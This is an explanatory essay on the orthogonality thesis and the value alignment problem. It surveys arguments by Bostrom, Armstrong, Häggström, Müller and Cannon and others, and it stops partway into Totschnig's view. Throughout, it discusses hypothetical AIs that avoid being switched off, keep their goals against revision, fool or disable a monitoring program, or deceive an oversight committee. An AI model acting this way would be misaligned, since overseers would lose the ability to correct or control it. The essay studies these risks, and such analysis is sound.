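# The orthogonality thesis and the value alignment problem: can intelligence and final goals vary independently?

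## What the orthogonality thesis says and what would count for or against it

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how a mind's intelligence relates to its motives. It bears on whether making a machine more intelligent would also give it better goals. Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that nobody can take this for granted, though many people expect it because they associate wisdom and learning in humans with curiosity, benevolence and restraint. Designers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds human intelligence) that values human welfare, but Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build one that values only the digits of pi.

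Highly intelligent people differ a good deal in their aims. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, opens *General Purpose Intelligence* with a list of scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, the amoral von Braun, the left-wing Oppenheimer and the right-wing von Neumann. The list is weak evidence at most, because Armstrong chose the names himself and all the scientists are human, with the same kind of brain.

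### The statement and its terms

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal".

The thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The axes meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. The graph is only an illustration. Goals have no natural order, so their axis has no real scale. To show how different an AI's goals could be from human motives, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another calculates decimals of pi forever, and a third makes as many paperclips as it can in all the space and time its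 actions could reach. He points out that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the end. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If the paperclip-maker studies metallurgy to make more paperclips, studying metallurgy is an instrumental goal and making paperclips is the final one. Armstrong's rough test for whether a system has a goal at all is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is among its goals. The test cannot show whether that goal is final or instrumental,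 which makes experiments on goals hard to interpret.

Whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe the instrumental conception as the usual one in computer science and as one of several. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of assumptions behind research on general AI, includes an alternative in which working out which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. Under that definition, a machine that excels at making paperclips is less intelligent than it seems, and the thesis is harder to defend. But the machine would behave the same way under either definition. Bostrom chose the instrumental conception because it bears most directly on what a system will do.

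"Agent" has two senses in this debate. In the broad sense, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their predicted effects, such as a chess program that looks several moves ahead. In *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021), a critique of Bostrom's framework, Dan Bruiger reserves the word for autopoietic systems, which continuously produce and maintain their own parts and boundary, as a living cell does. He calls every other system a tool, including the chess program. Below, "agent" has the broad sense unless qualified.

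Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, because staying in existence, keeping their present goals and gaining resources help with almost any aim. A sufficiently intelligent agent whose final goal was to calculate pi would therefore have reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, even if it did not value survival for its own sake.

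### Exceptions

Bostrom writes "more or less" to allow for exceptions, and he lists three. First, a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motives, since these take up memory. Second, to have a goal at all, an agent may need to connect it to its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. The third exception concerns minds that can modify themselves. For example, one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

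Bostrom calls these constraints weak. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a sceptical reply, raises the possibility that memory and processing capacity strongly constrain an agent's motives. That may well be right for small systems. A thermostat, for example, cannot have the goal of a just society. But the constraint weakens as capacity grows, and worries about AI concern the most intelligent systems, which have room for both complicated and trivial goals.

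Armstrong concedes more than Bostrom does, writing that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. An agent with such a goal might start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Other goals are too unwieldy for an agent to function, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. Armstrong excludes both kinds and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to their intelligence. He also drops the lower part of the graph, arguing that one can always make an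 agent stupider.

The thesis is also ambiguous about environments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates the claim that any pairing of intelligence and final goals is workable in every environment from the claim that each pairing is workable in at least one. The paper's counterexamples depend on the environment, so they count only against the first claim. Bostrom had already described cases of this sort. For instance, if potential partners can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal, so that others will trade with it. An intelligent agent can therefore have reasons to change its final goals. This limits how stable some pairings are but leaves open whether they can exist.

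### Three readings

People who argue about the thesis are often arguing about different claims. The AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong form. A third claim, stronger than either, is also often called the orthogonality thesis. Since the 2020 paper on environments uses "strong" and "weak" differently, descriptive names are less likely to cause confusion.

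On the **possibility reading**, agents with any combination of intelligence and goal could exist. The claim covers all possible designs, so a particular design may still suit some goals badly. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a mathematically specified agent that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. It could not easily be made to care about the number of diamonds in the world, but some other design might. The possibility reading also doesn't imply that an agent's goals and abilities are separate parts that an engineer could swap out. One reader made this correction in reply to *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that for any goal there is some possible system that would try to carry it out, and that this may hold even if no existing system's goals and abilities can be separated so neatly.

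To refute the possibility reading, a critic would have to name a feasible goal and show that no highly intelligent system of any design could have it. Armstrong points out that the critic must therefore claim that a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would still fail to build such a system. A single working example would show only that its own combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

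On one reading of the orthogonality thesis, a goal makes an intelligent agent harder to build only to the extent that the goal itself is hard to pursue. Yudkowsky illustrates this with aliens who offer people enormous wealth for every paperclip they make. People would find nothing especially hard about questions such as how many paperclips a given plan would yield. They would also remember to eat, do research and keep their factories running, because all of it would lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that if this reasoning is manageable for someone who wants the payment, it should be just as manageable for an agent that wants the paperclips for their own sake.

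A handicap that only the unpaid agent has would be evidence against this reading. Suppose an intelligent system could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blind spot spread to its other thinking. The paid humans wouldn't need the blind spot and could become more capable. The no-extra-cost reading would then be false, but the possibility reading could still be true, since a somewhat handicapped paperclip-maker might be very intelligent.

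On this reading, some goals can still be harder to achieve than others. If the aliens instead paid for the universe's complete quantum state to yield zero under a certain cryptographic function, nobody would know where to begin, and neither would an agent that wanted this for its own sake. An agent can have a goal without being able to make progress on it. Armstrong points out that the goal can even be impossible, such as disproving a basic rule of logic.

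The **tendency reading** is that the agents people build will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. Neither Bostrom's statement nor Yudkowsky's two forms contain this claim. But the word "orthogonal" suggests it, because statisticians use the word for uncorrelated variables. So does the picture of a vast space of goals with only a small acceptable region, which a random draw would almost surely miss. Engineers, however, do not choose goals at random. Armstrong writes that a specific team will build the first human-level AIs with specific methods and aims, and will probably concentrate on a narrow part of the space of goals. The team may miss its target, but how often and by how much are empirical questions.

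Evidence against the tendency reading can leave the possibility reading intact. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge as they learn to predict and produce text from huge quantities of human writing, and that this helps them pick out what is relevant to a request. If he is right, and if better models of this kind also absorb the values better, then intelligence and values rise together in the most widely used AI systems, and the tendency reading is false for them. This would not rule out another team building an equally capable system by another method and giving it the goal of making paperclips, just as a strong correlation between height and weight in a population does not make a tall, thin person impossible.

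Heylighen concludes more broadly that any intelligent system whose values were separate from its intelligence would face the frame problem: it would have far too many possibilities to search through and no way to tell which ones matter. Because this argument concerns whether such a system could work at all, it threatens the no-extra-cost reading if it succeeds, and perhaps the possibility reading too. But it needs separate support, because observations of language models show only how one family of systems acquired its values.

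Two other papers challenge the tendency reading. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that, among agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete, selection favours goals that work through intelligence and keeping options open. It does not promise that such goals would suit humans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new surroundings pursues something other than what its training was meant to instil. In one well-known case, the system collects keys and ignores the chests they open. According to the paper, no such example comes close to the degree of error that catastrophe scenarios need, many of the examples involve very simple systems, and any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. The first two points are fair reasons not to extrapolate from toy cases,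 though new cases could overturn them. The third is weaker than it looks, because explaining what people want shows that a system has that knowledge, and the dispute is over whether it would also act on it.

Bostrom does make one claim about likelihood, or close to it, which is that simple goals like counting sand are easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values. This is compatible with the no-extra-difficulty reading, since human values may simply be a harder goal. But Bostrom's claim does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, and it may not hold for every method of building an AI. If Heylighen is right about language models, training on human text gives them many human values without anyone deliberately adding them, and building a machine whose only goal was calculating pi would take additional work.

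### The value alignment problem and what it depends on

The value alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend. The concern is older than the orthogonality thesis. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people using machines they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, compares the difficulty to the legend of King Midas, which Heylighen retells. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot to make an exception for his food and the people he loved. According to Heylighen, people similarly rely on most of their values without being able to list them.

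The alignment problem depends on the possibility reading, but unacceptable pairings of intelligence and goals must be possible in systems that people could build, not only in ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Armstrong distinguishes the two cases and grants that his arguments do not prove the thesis for buildable systems, though he thinks they make it considerably more likely. If this narrower claim is true, a developer can make a system highly intelligent and still end up with goals that nobody wanted, so alignment is a separate task from increasing intelligence. That task has a solution only if high intelligence can also go with good goals. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis helps the developer here, because if any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a kind one.

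None of this requires the tendency reading. But the size and urgency of the problem depend on what developers are likely to produce, and the possibility reading provides almost no information about that. Writers in the field sometimes blur the two readings. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), for example, takes the thesis to imply that "Beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter", but the thesis supports only the weaker claim that they need not emerge. Even the weaker claim is a serious warning to designers, and Armstrong thinks a warning is the main thing they should take from the thesis.

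Bostrom cautions in a footnote that even when a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, whether that goal is arbitrary or respects human beings. This would be true even if engineers already knew how to build the intelligence. Someone who accepts the thesis can therefore think alignment is very hard or fairly easy.

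### Bruiger's challenge

Bruiger rejects the thesis and much of the framework around it. He argues that a fully autonomous AI would have to be an autopoietic (self-producing) system, whose only final goal is its own existence. In his view, an arbitrary final goal such as making paperclips therefore makes no sense for a true agent. Tools are allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves, and any goals they serve belong to their programmers. Bruiger treats value alignment as one side of mutual control, in which each of two agents tries to shape what the other does or wants. People try to align the machine, and the machine may come to align people, much as advertising and propaganda already do. He adds that controlling a learning system means interfering in a complex system, with effects that nobody foresees. He recommends building task-specific tools with a limited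 capacity to improve themselves, and not building artificial agents.

It is unclear which reading Bruiger means to deny. He calls the thesis simply untrue for "genuine agents", which sounds like a denial of the possibility reading. Elsewhere he allows that people could adopt any goal "in principle as an ideal" but says that in fact they do not, which is closer to a denial of the tendency reading. His argument also depends heavily on his narrow definition of an agent. Suppose a machine plans brilliantly and fills a continent with paperclips, but does not maintain its own body. Bruiger and Bostrom could agree on everything the machine does, yet Bruiger would class it as a tool carrying out a reckless instruction and Bostrom as an example of the thesis.

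Even if Bruiger is right, the alignment problem remains. Intelligence would remove it only by bringing acceptable goals with it, and a machine whose only final goal is its own existence does not obviously have those. His two further claims, about mutual control and unforeseen effects, can be true whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true, and they need different evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Reading it can test |
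|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Possibility: whether some pairing of intelligence and goal involves a contradiction |
| Formal models of agents | Possibility, and no-extra-cost for idealised agents |
| Living things | Tendency, among organisms that evolved |
| Experiments on trained models | No-extra-cost and tendency, for the training methods in question; possibility, for the pairings they produce |
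| Simulations and case reports of intervention | None of the three; they test Bruiger's claim about unforeseen effects |
| AI systems in use | Tendency, among the systems that people have chosen to build |

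## Philosophical arguments about intelligence, reason and motivation

### Hume on belief and desire

Many people who doubt the orthogonality thesis argue roughly that a very intelligent mind would learn a great deal, including what is good and bad, and that this knowledge would make it want to act accordingly. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied the last step. He held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Someone who believes it will rain picks up an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Likewise, on Hume's view, someone could be certain that giving to famine relief is good and still not give, if they had no desire to do good.

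Bostrom draws on this view because, if it is right, an AI could learn every moral truth without gaining a new final goal. Armstrong describes the orthogonality thesis as related to, but narrower than, Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent.

Hume's view doesn't establish the thesis by itself. It rules out only that intelligence shapes goals through belief. A system might still have to want certain things, such as to find out about its surroundings, before it can become very intelligent. Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that critics of the thesis need to show that some problem-solving abilities require particular final goals. Heylighen comes close to attempting this when he argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, but most of the philosophical objections concern belief.

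Philosophers still argue about whether Hume was right, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if he was wrong.

An agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any motive that its beliefs produce. Even if believing an act to be wrong always creates some reluctance to do it, an AI with a strong enough desire for paperclips would do it anyway. This is plausible because people often do things they believe to be wrong. A critic would have to hold that moral beliefs override competing desires in a sufficiently intelligent mind, and explain why they so often fail to do so in humans.

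An AI might also be highly intelligent without holding the moral beliefs that would motivate it. An AI that negotiates with people has to predict what they will resent, so it needs beliefs about their moral views. But it can believe that people consider lying wrong without believing that lying is wrong, and only the belief that lying is wrong would give it a motive not to lie. The difference is hard to detect from outside. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites research that found consistently high moral understanding in language models, but a model might give the same answers whether it held moral beliefs or only beliefs about human morality.

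Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory of how beliefs motivate would not apply to such a system. He gives no example, and he adds the condition that designers could make the system pursue any given final goal, which comes close to assuming the thesis. The other two suggestions are better supported, and the thesis holds if either is correct.

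### Irrational but not unintelligent

Some preferences look irrational however skilfully a person acts on them. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no theory about Tuesdays that explains this, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

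Parfit argued that it is irrational for a man to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that such a man need not be unintelligent. He could compare surgeons, work out recovery times and book an excruciating operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. He might even have to plan better than other people, because he will want to cancel when Tuesday comes and must make sure on Monday that he can't.

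The word "rational" can refer to skill at choosing means to ends, which Bostrom calls intelligence, or to sensitivity to what there is objective reason to want, if there are such reasons. Parfit's man has plenty of the skill but, if Parfit is right, lacks some of the sensitivity. An AI with the same combination could still be very powerful.

Bostrom's point includes the substantive claim that the skill can exist without the sensitivity, though a critic might complain that he wins the point by definition. Parfit's story supports this claim because the man's behaviour involves no obvious contradiction. The story is therefore some evidence for the possibility reading of the thesis, but it is no evidence that anyone could build or raise such a mind, and the man differs from ordinary people in only one narrow respect.

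### The moral realist's objection

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral truths resemble mathematical truths, a superintelligence might discover them much as it would discover theorems. *Against Coercion* (2026) presents a recent version of this idea: if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align itself with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Armstrong cites an earlier version by Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that a principle of consistency commits every agent to respecting other agents' freedom and well-being.

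Bostrom replies with the distinction he drew from Parfit. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them is bound to act on them, an agent could reason superbly about means and ends while lacking whatever faculty full comprehension requires. *Against Coercion* is open to the same reply because its claim is limited to an AI that is a "genuine moral agent", and so does not cover one that plans superbly without being a moral agent in that sense.

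In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) writes that the moral realist would have to prove that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that has learned it will be compelled to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his case for the orthogonality thesis.

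Metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, are divided on these claims. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate or give reasons, and about 45% towards externalism, which denies this. The realist's objection depends on both realism and internalism, so at most about 41% could have favoured both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

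Even if internalism is true, an AI may not act on its moral judgements. Dung points out that many internalists accept only the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh the moral one. An AI might not be psychologically normal in the relevant sense, and its other motives might be stronger.

He also argues that the strongest form of internalism would not help. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on what people ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of it. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging that she ought to act, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without its full meaning. Strong internalism therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns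 everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the announcement did not express a genuine moral judgement.

A realist could answer that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements because it surpasses humans at everything. But this would make moral motivation part of the definition of superintelligence, and the realist would still have to show that a machine without that motivation could not plan better than humans.

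Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing an AI's moral responsiveness might damage its general problem-solving. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that an AI could reason well about morality without caring about it. This reply answers Railton only if moral responsiveness means understanding morality. If it also includes being motivated by morality, his suggestion threatens the reading of the thesis on which no final goal makes high intelligence harder to achieve, because an AI without moral motives would be less capable in general. However, Railton's evidence comes from human brains, and Dung notes that Railton does not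 claim every possible superintelligence would be moral.

In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, which may suggest that intelligence helps people see moral truths. But Einstein, who was Jewish, had reason to oppose Hitler regardless of his intelligence. And Armstrong's list of scientists, which is no better as a sample, includes the Nobel laureate Philipp Lenard, a prominent Nazi.

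Even if the realist proved all of this, humans might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and almost everything else is used to maximise pleasure. An AI that did what is objectively right might therefore fail to do what people intend.

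*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the orthogonality thesis as the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as the objective moral good. To refute it, a moral realist would also have to show that high intelligence guarantees moral goals. An argument that intelligent systems are somewhat more likely to be moral would be good news, but it would not refute the thesis.

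### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong sets moral realism aside. He says that philosophers cannot currently settle the dispute over it by observation, whereas the question of which motives people could code into an AI is mainly empirical. His 2013 paper defends his restricted version of the thesis in three steps.

**Such agents can exist.** Armstrong begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, which pursue whatever reward signal they receive. A reward can be based on any measurable goal, so for any such goal there is an ideal agent that pursues it very well. These agents need impossible or enormous computing resources, so he imagines asking one to design a smaller agent that could exist in the real universe and would accomplish the same goal. It doesn't matter that the designer could never exist, because Armstrong only wants to know whether such a design is possible.

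The argument shows that the ideal designer would find the most effective real-world agent for its goal, but not that this agent would be highly intelligent. If some goal crippled every finite mind that held it, the designer would have to settle for a crippled mind or build an intelligent agent that served the goal without having it as a final goal, much as an employee serves a company for the wages.

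Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that, for some goal, no evolutionary pressure and no pattern of training by reward could ever produce an efficient agent that followed it. They must also accept that no alien civilisation could build such an agent, and that even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything known about human nature.

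These consequences do sound implausible, but they are not separate pieces of evidence. Armstrong acknowledges that they follow from denying the thesis and illustrate how strong that denial is. A single principle that ruled out one such agent would rule out all of them. The example of a motivated society also supports the thesis less than it seems to. People will do almost anything for enough money or under a serious enough threat, but the task is then an instrumental goal for them, and a critic of the thesis can agree that intelligent beings pursue any goal instrumentally. Critics still face the challenge of naming a goal that no possible design could have, and the general objections from moral realism do not meet it.

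**Humans who could build human-level AI could give it many different goals.** If engineers built an AI around an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, they could change its goals by replacing the function. Armstrong doesn't rely on this case, since neural networks and humans don't work that way. He argues from the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If engineers could copy human brains digitally, they could build an AI with any goal that some human has had. They could then push the goals further by rewarding a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also try to replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips" in the mind of a dedicated charity worker, though Armstrong admits this is more speculative.

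One of Armstrong's proposals starts from a person with a gun to their head. The victim's final goal is to stay alive, so doing what the gunman wants becomes an instrumental goal that the victim pursues with full intelligence. Armstrong suggests putting both parties inside one AI. A simple program checks whether some goal is being met and punishes or erases the rest of the system if it isn't. The rest is a human-level intelligence that cares above all about surviving. The AI as a whole then pursues the chosen goal, which can be any goal the simple program can measure.

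The intelligent part may not obey the monitor for long, because it would do just as well by disabling or fooling it. The monitor might be easy to fool, since Armstrong says it need not be particularly intelligent. He expects a human-like mind to adopt the imposed goals as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, but an AI may not respond this way.

The range of human motives is stronger evidence, because it comes from real minds at roughly the level of intelligence in question. It shows that people with human intelligence can have many different goals. It doesn't cover goals that no human has ever held for their own sake, and for those Armstrong relies on his more speculative methods.

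**The same holds for superintelligence.** Armstrong considers this the most vulnerable step, because people would have to create a superintelligence by some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He says the thesis could fail through incompleteness, where humans could not build a superintelligence with certain large categories of goals, or through convergence, where every superintelligence they built would end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but critics usually have convergence in mind.

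Armstrong argues against convergence by considering an AI's designers, who would do everything they could to make the superintelligence share their goals. Immoral designers would program their AI not to care about morality. In his view, if convergence were true, they would fail every time, even if they knew about convergence and took precautions against it. He also says that convergence sounds more plausible for "rational beings" than for "superefficient algorithms", and he repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

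Engineers do fail to give systems the goals they intended, but Armstrong asks why these failures should lead to the same few goals. Ordinary error would make goals more varied, so believers in convergence need to explain why very different systems would end up with similar ones. Moral truth could explain this, but only if the realist's claims hold. Armstrong acknowledges that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, since some types of goal might be unreachable for reasons unrelated to convergence.

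Armstrong's other main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, is possible. If people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that Oracles are impossible, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if only systems with certain goals could do this.

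The combined system might fall well short of the Oracle's own abilities, because it would be limited by the questions its human-level half thought to ask. A believer in convergence would also expect the Oracle itself to acquire the common goal, and perhaps to refuse to help with other goals. Armstrong can fairly respond that a machine that only answers questions seems too modest to be impossible, but he hasn't shown that people could build one. He also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs check everything a superintelligence does, but concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can deceive any committee.

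Armstrong claims only that the thesis is more likely, but unproved, for agents that people could build, which is fair. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his paper ambiguous about whether it defends more than theoretical possibility. His fallback claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals could lead readers to think that all goals are about equally likely, which none of the three steps supports.

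### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it may not support the conclusions that people draw from it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon would accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

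Müller and Cannon say that people who argue AI will escape human control imagine something like human intelligence but more of it. Such general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis uses only instrumental intelligence, as Bostrom defines it.

Müller and Cannon first try reading both premises as claims about general intelligence. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities should be able to do so too. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would then have to say that the AI cannot reflect on its goals, could reflect but would not, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

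Müller and Cannon then consider reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess program plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take a wider view of its problem and realise that it could win more games by securing its electricity supply or killing its opponents. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view like a general would stop before considering whether its goals are any good.

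Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. According to the standard picture, the program could work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly could not consider that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided. Müller and Cannon see no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it could not. They conclude that the standard argument is unsound, though they still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

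In his reply, Häggström goes through the four possibilities. A superintelligence would certainly be able to reflect on its goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. It would also act on whatever goals it had after reflecting, because AI researchers define a goal as what the system acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on its design. The disagreement is about whether it would revise those goals.

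Suppose something prompts a paperclip-maker to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for "better". While it is still deciding, its goal is paperclips, so it compares the choices by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its present goal will almost always lead to more. Dung gives a more everyday example, in which someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to become a person who might join the other side.

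Häggström describes one kind of exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip-maker, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker works out that obeying yields more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It has a good reason to change its final goal, but that reason depends on its original goal of making paperclips.

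He answers the puzzle about the Go program by distinguishing between an AI's ability to consider a thought and its willingness to accept it. The program can consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, but may not accept it. Greater intelligence doesn't make someone more likely to accept every proposition they can consider, and it makes them less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the proposition is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can accept the proposition and carry on, because its goal involves neither.

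### Whether reflection gives a reason to change a goal

Häggström has the stronger argument about equivocation. Müller and Cannon intend their example of the general to show an intelligence that goes beyond the instrumental kind, but she abandons the battle in order to win the war. Her reasoning is broader than the soldier's but still serves a fixed end. She would go beyond instrumental reasoning only if she asked whether the war was worth winning. To escape human control, an AI needs to understand computers, people and institutions well enough to outmanoeuvre them, but it does not need to ask whether its own goal is worth pursuing. The same notion of intelligence, instrumental skill across a wide range of subjects, therefore seems to fit both premises.

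Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to say such an AI could not think about ethics, but the orthogonality thesis does not require that claim. An agent can consider a question, answer it correctly and not care about the answer. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reaches a related conclusion while criticising the thesis. It argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to judge the relative value and justification of the steps towards it, but that the final goal can remain an axiom.

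People can revise a goal through reflection when they have another concern to judge it by, and they usually have one. A woman who gives up a political career for her family already cared about her family, or had wider hopes for her life that the career was failing to meet. An AI with several goals, or with a goal it understood only vaguely, might revise its aims in the same way. An AI with one definite final goal has no other concern to judge it by, so reflection gives it no motive to change unless an objective moral truth can motivate it without relying on an existing desire. The dispute therefore returns to moral realism.

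Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so that there is nothing for reflection to discover. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't need relativism, because they can agree that making paperclips is objectively a terrible goal and still doubt that this fact would motivate an AI. The other assumption is that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who assumes this no longer needs orthogonality, and they ask whether an AI without motivation would pose a risk at all. But an AI can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to make paperclips, a combination that is possible according to the orthogonality thesis.

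The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip-maker could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. The argument from reflection shows that an agent with such a goal would have little reason to abandon it, but leaves open whether a very intelligent system would have one.

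Dung suggests two explanations for why humans seem to change their final goals when an AI would not. The first is that humans' only truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. The second is that humans and AI systems may be different kinds of agent. The first does not easily explain hunger strikers, who seem to value something for its own sake more than food. The second is more plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how AI systems work, and philosophical argument alone cannot confirm it.

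### Totschnig on revising final goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) challenges the idea of a stable final goal. Totschnig argues that a general AI could be autonomous in the sense philosophers have used since Kant, meaning that it could decide for itself what goal or principle to act on. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, for a machine that can operate without human guidance.

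Totschnig criticizes what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal. According to this argument, the agent judges every action by its final goal. Changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, and no higher goal could justify the change. Totschnig thinks the argument relies on the false assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He gives two reasons why a goal depends on beliefs.

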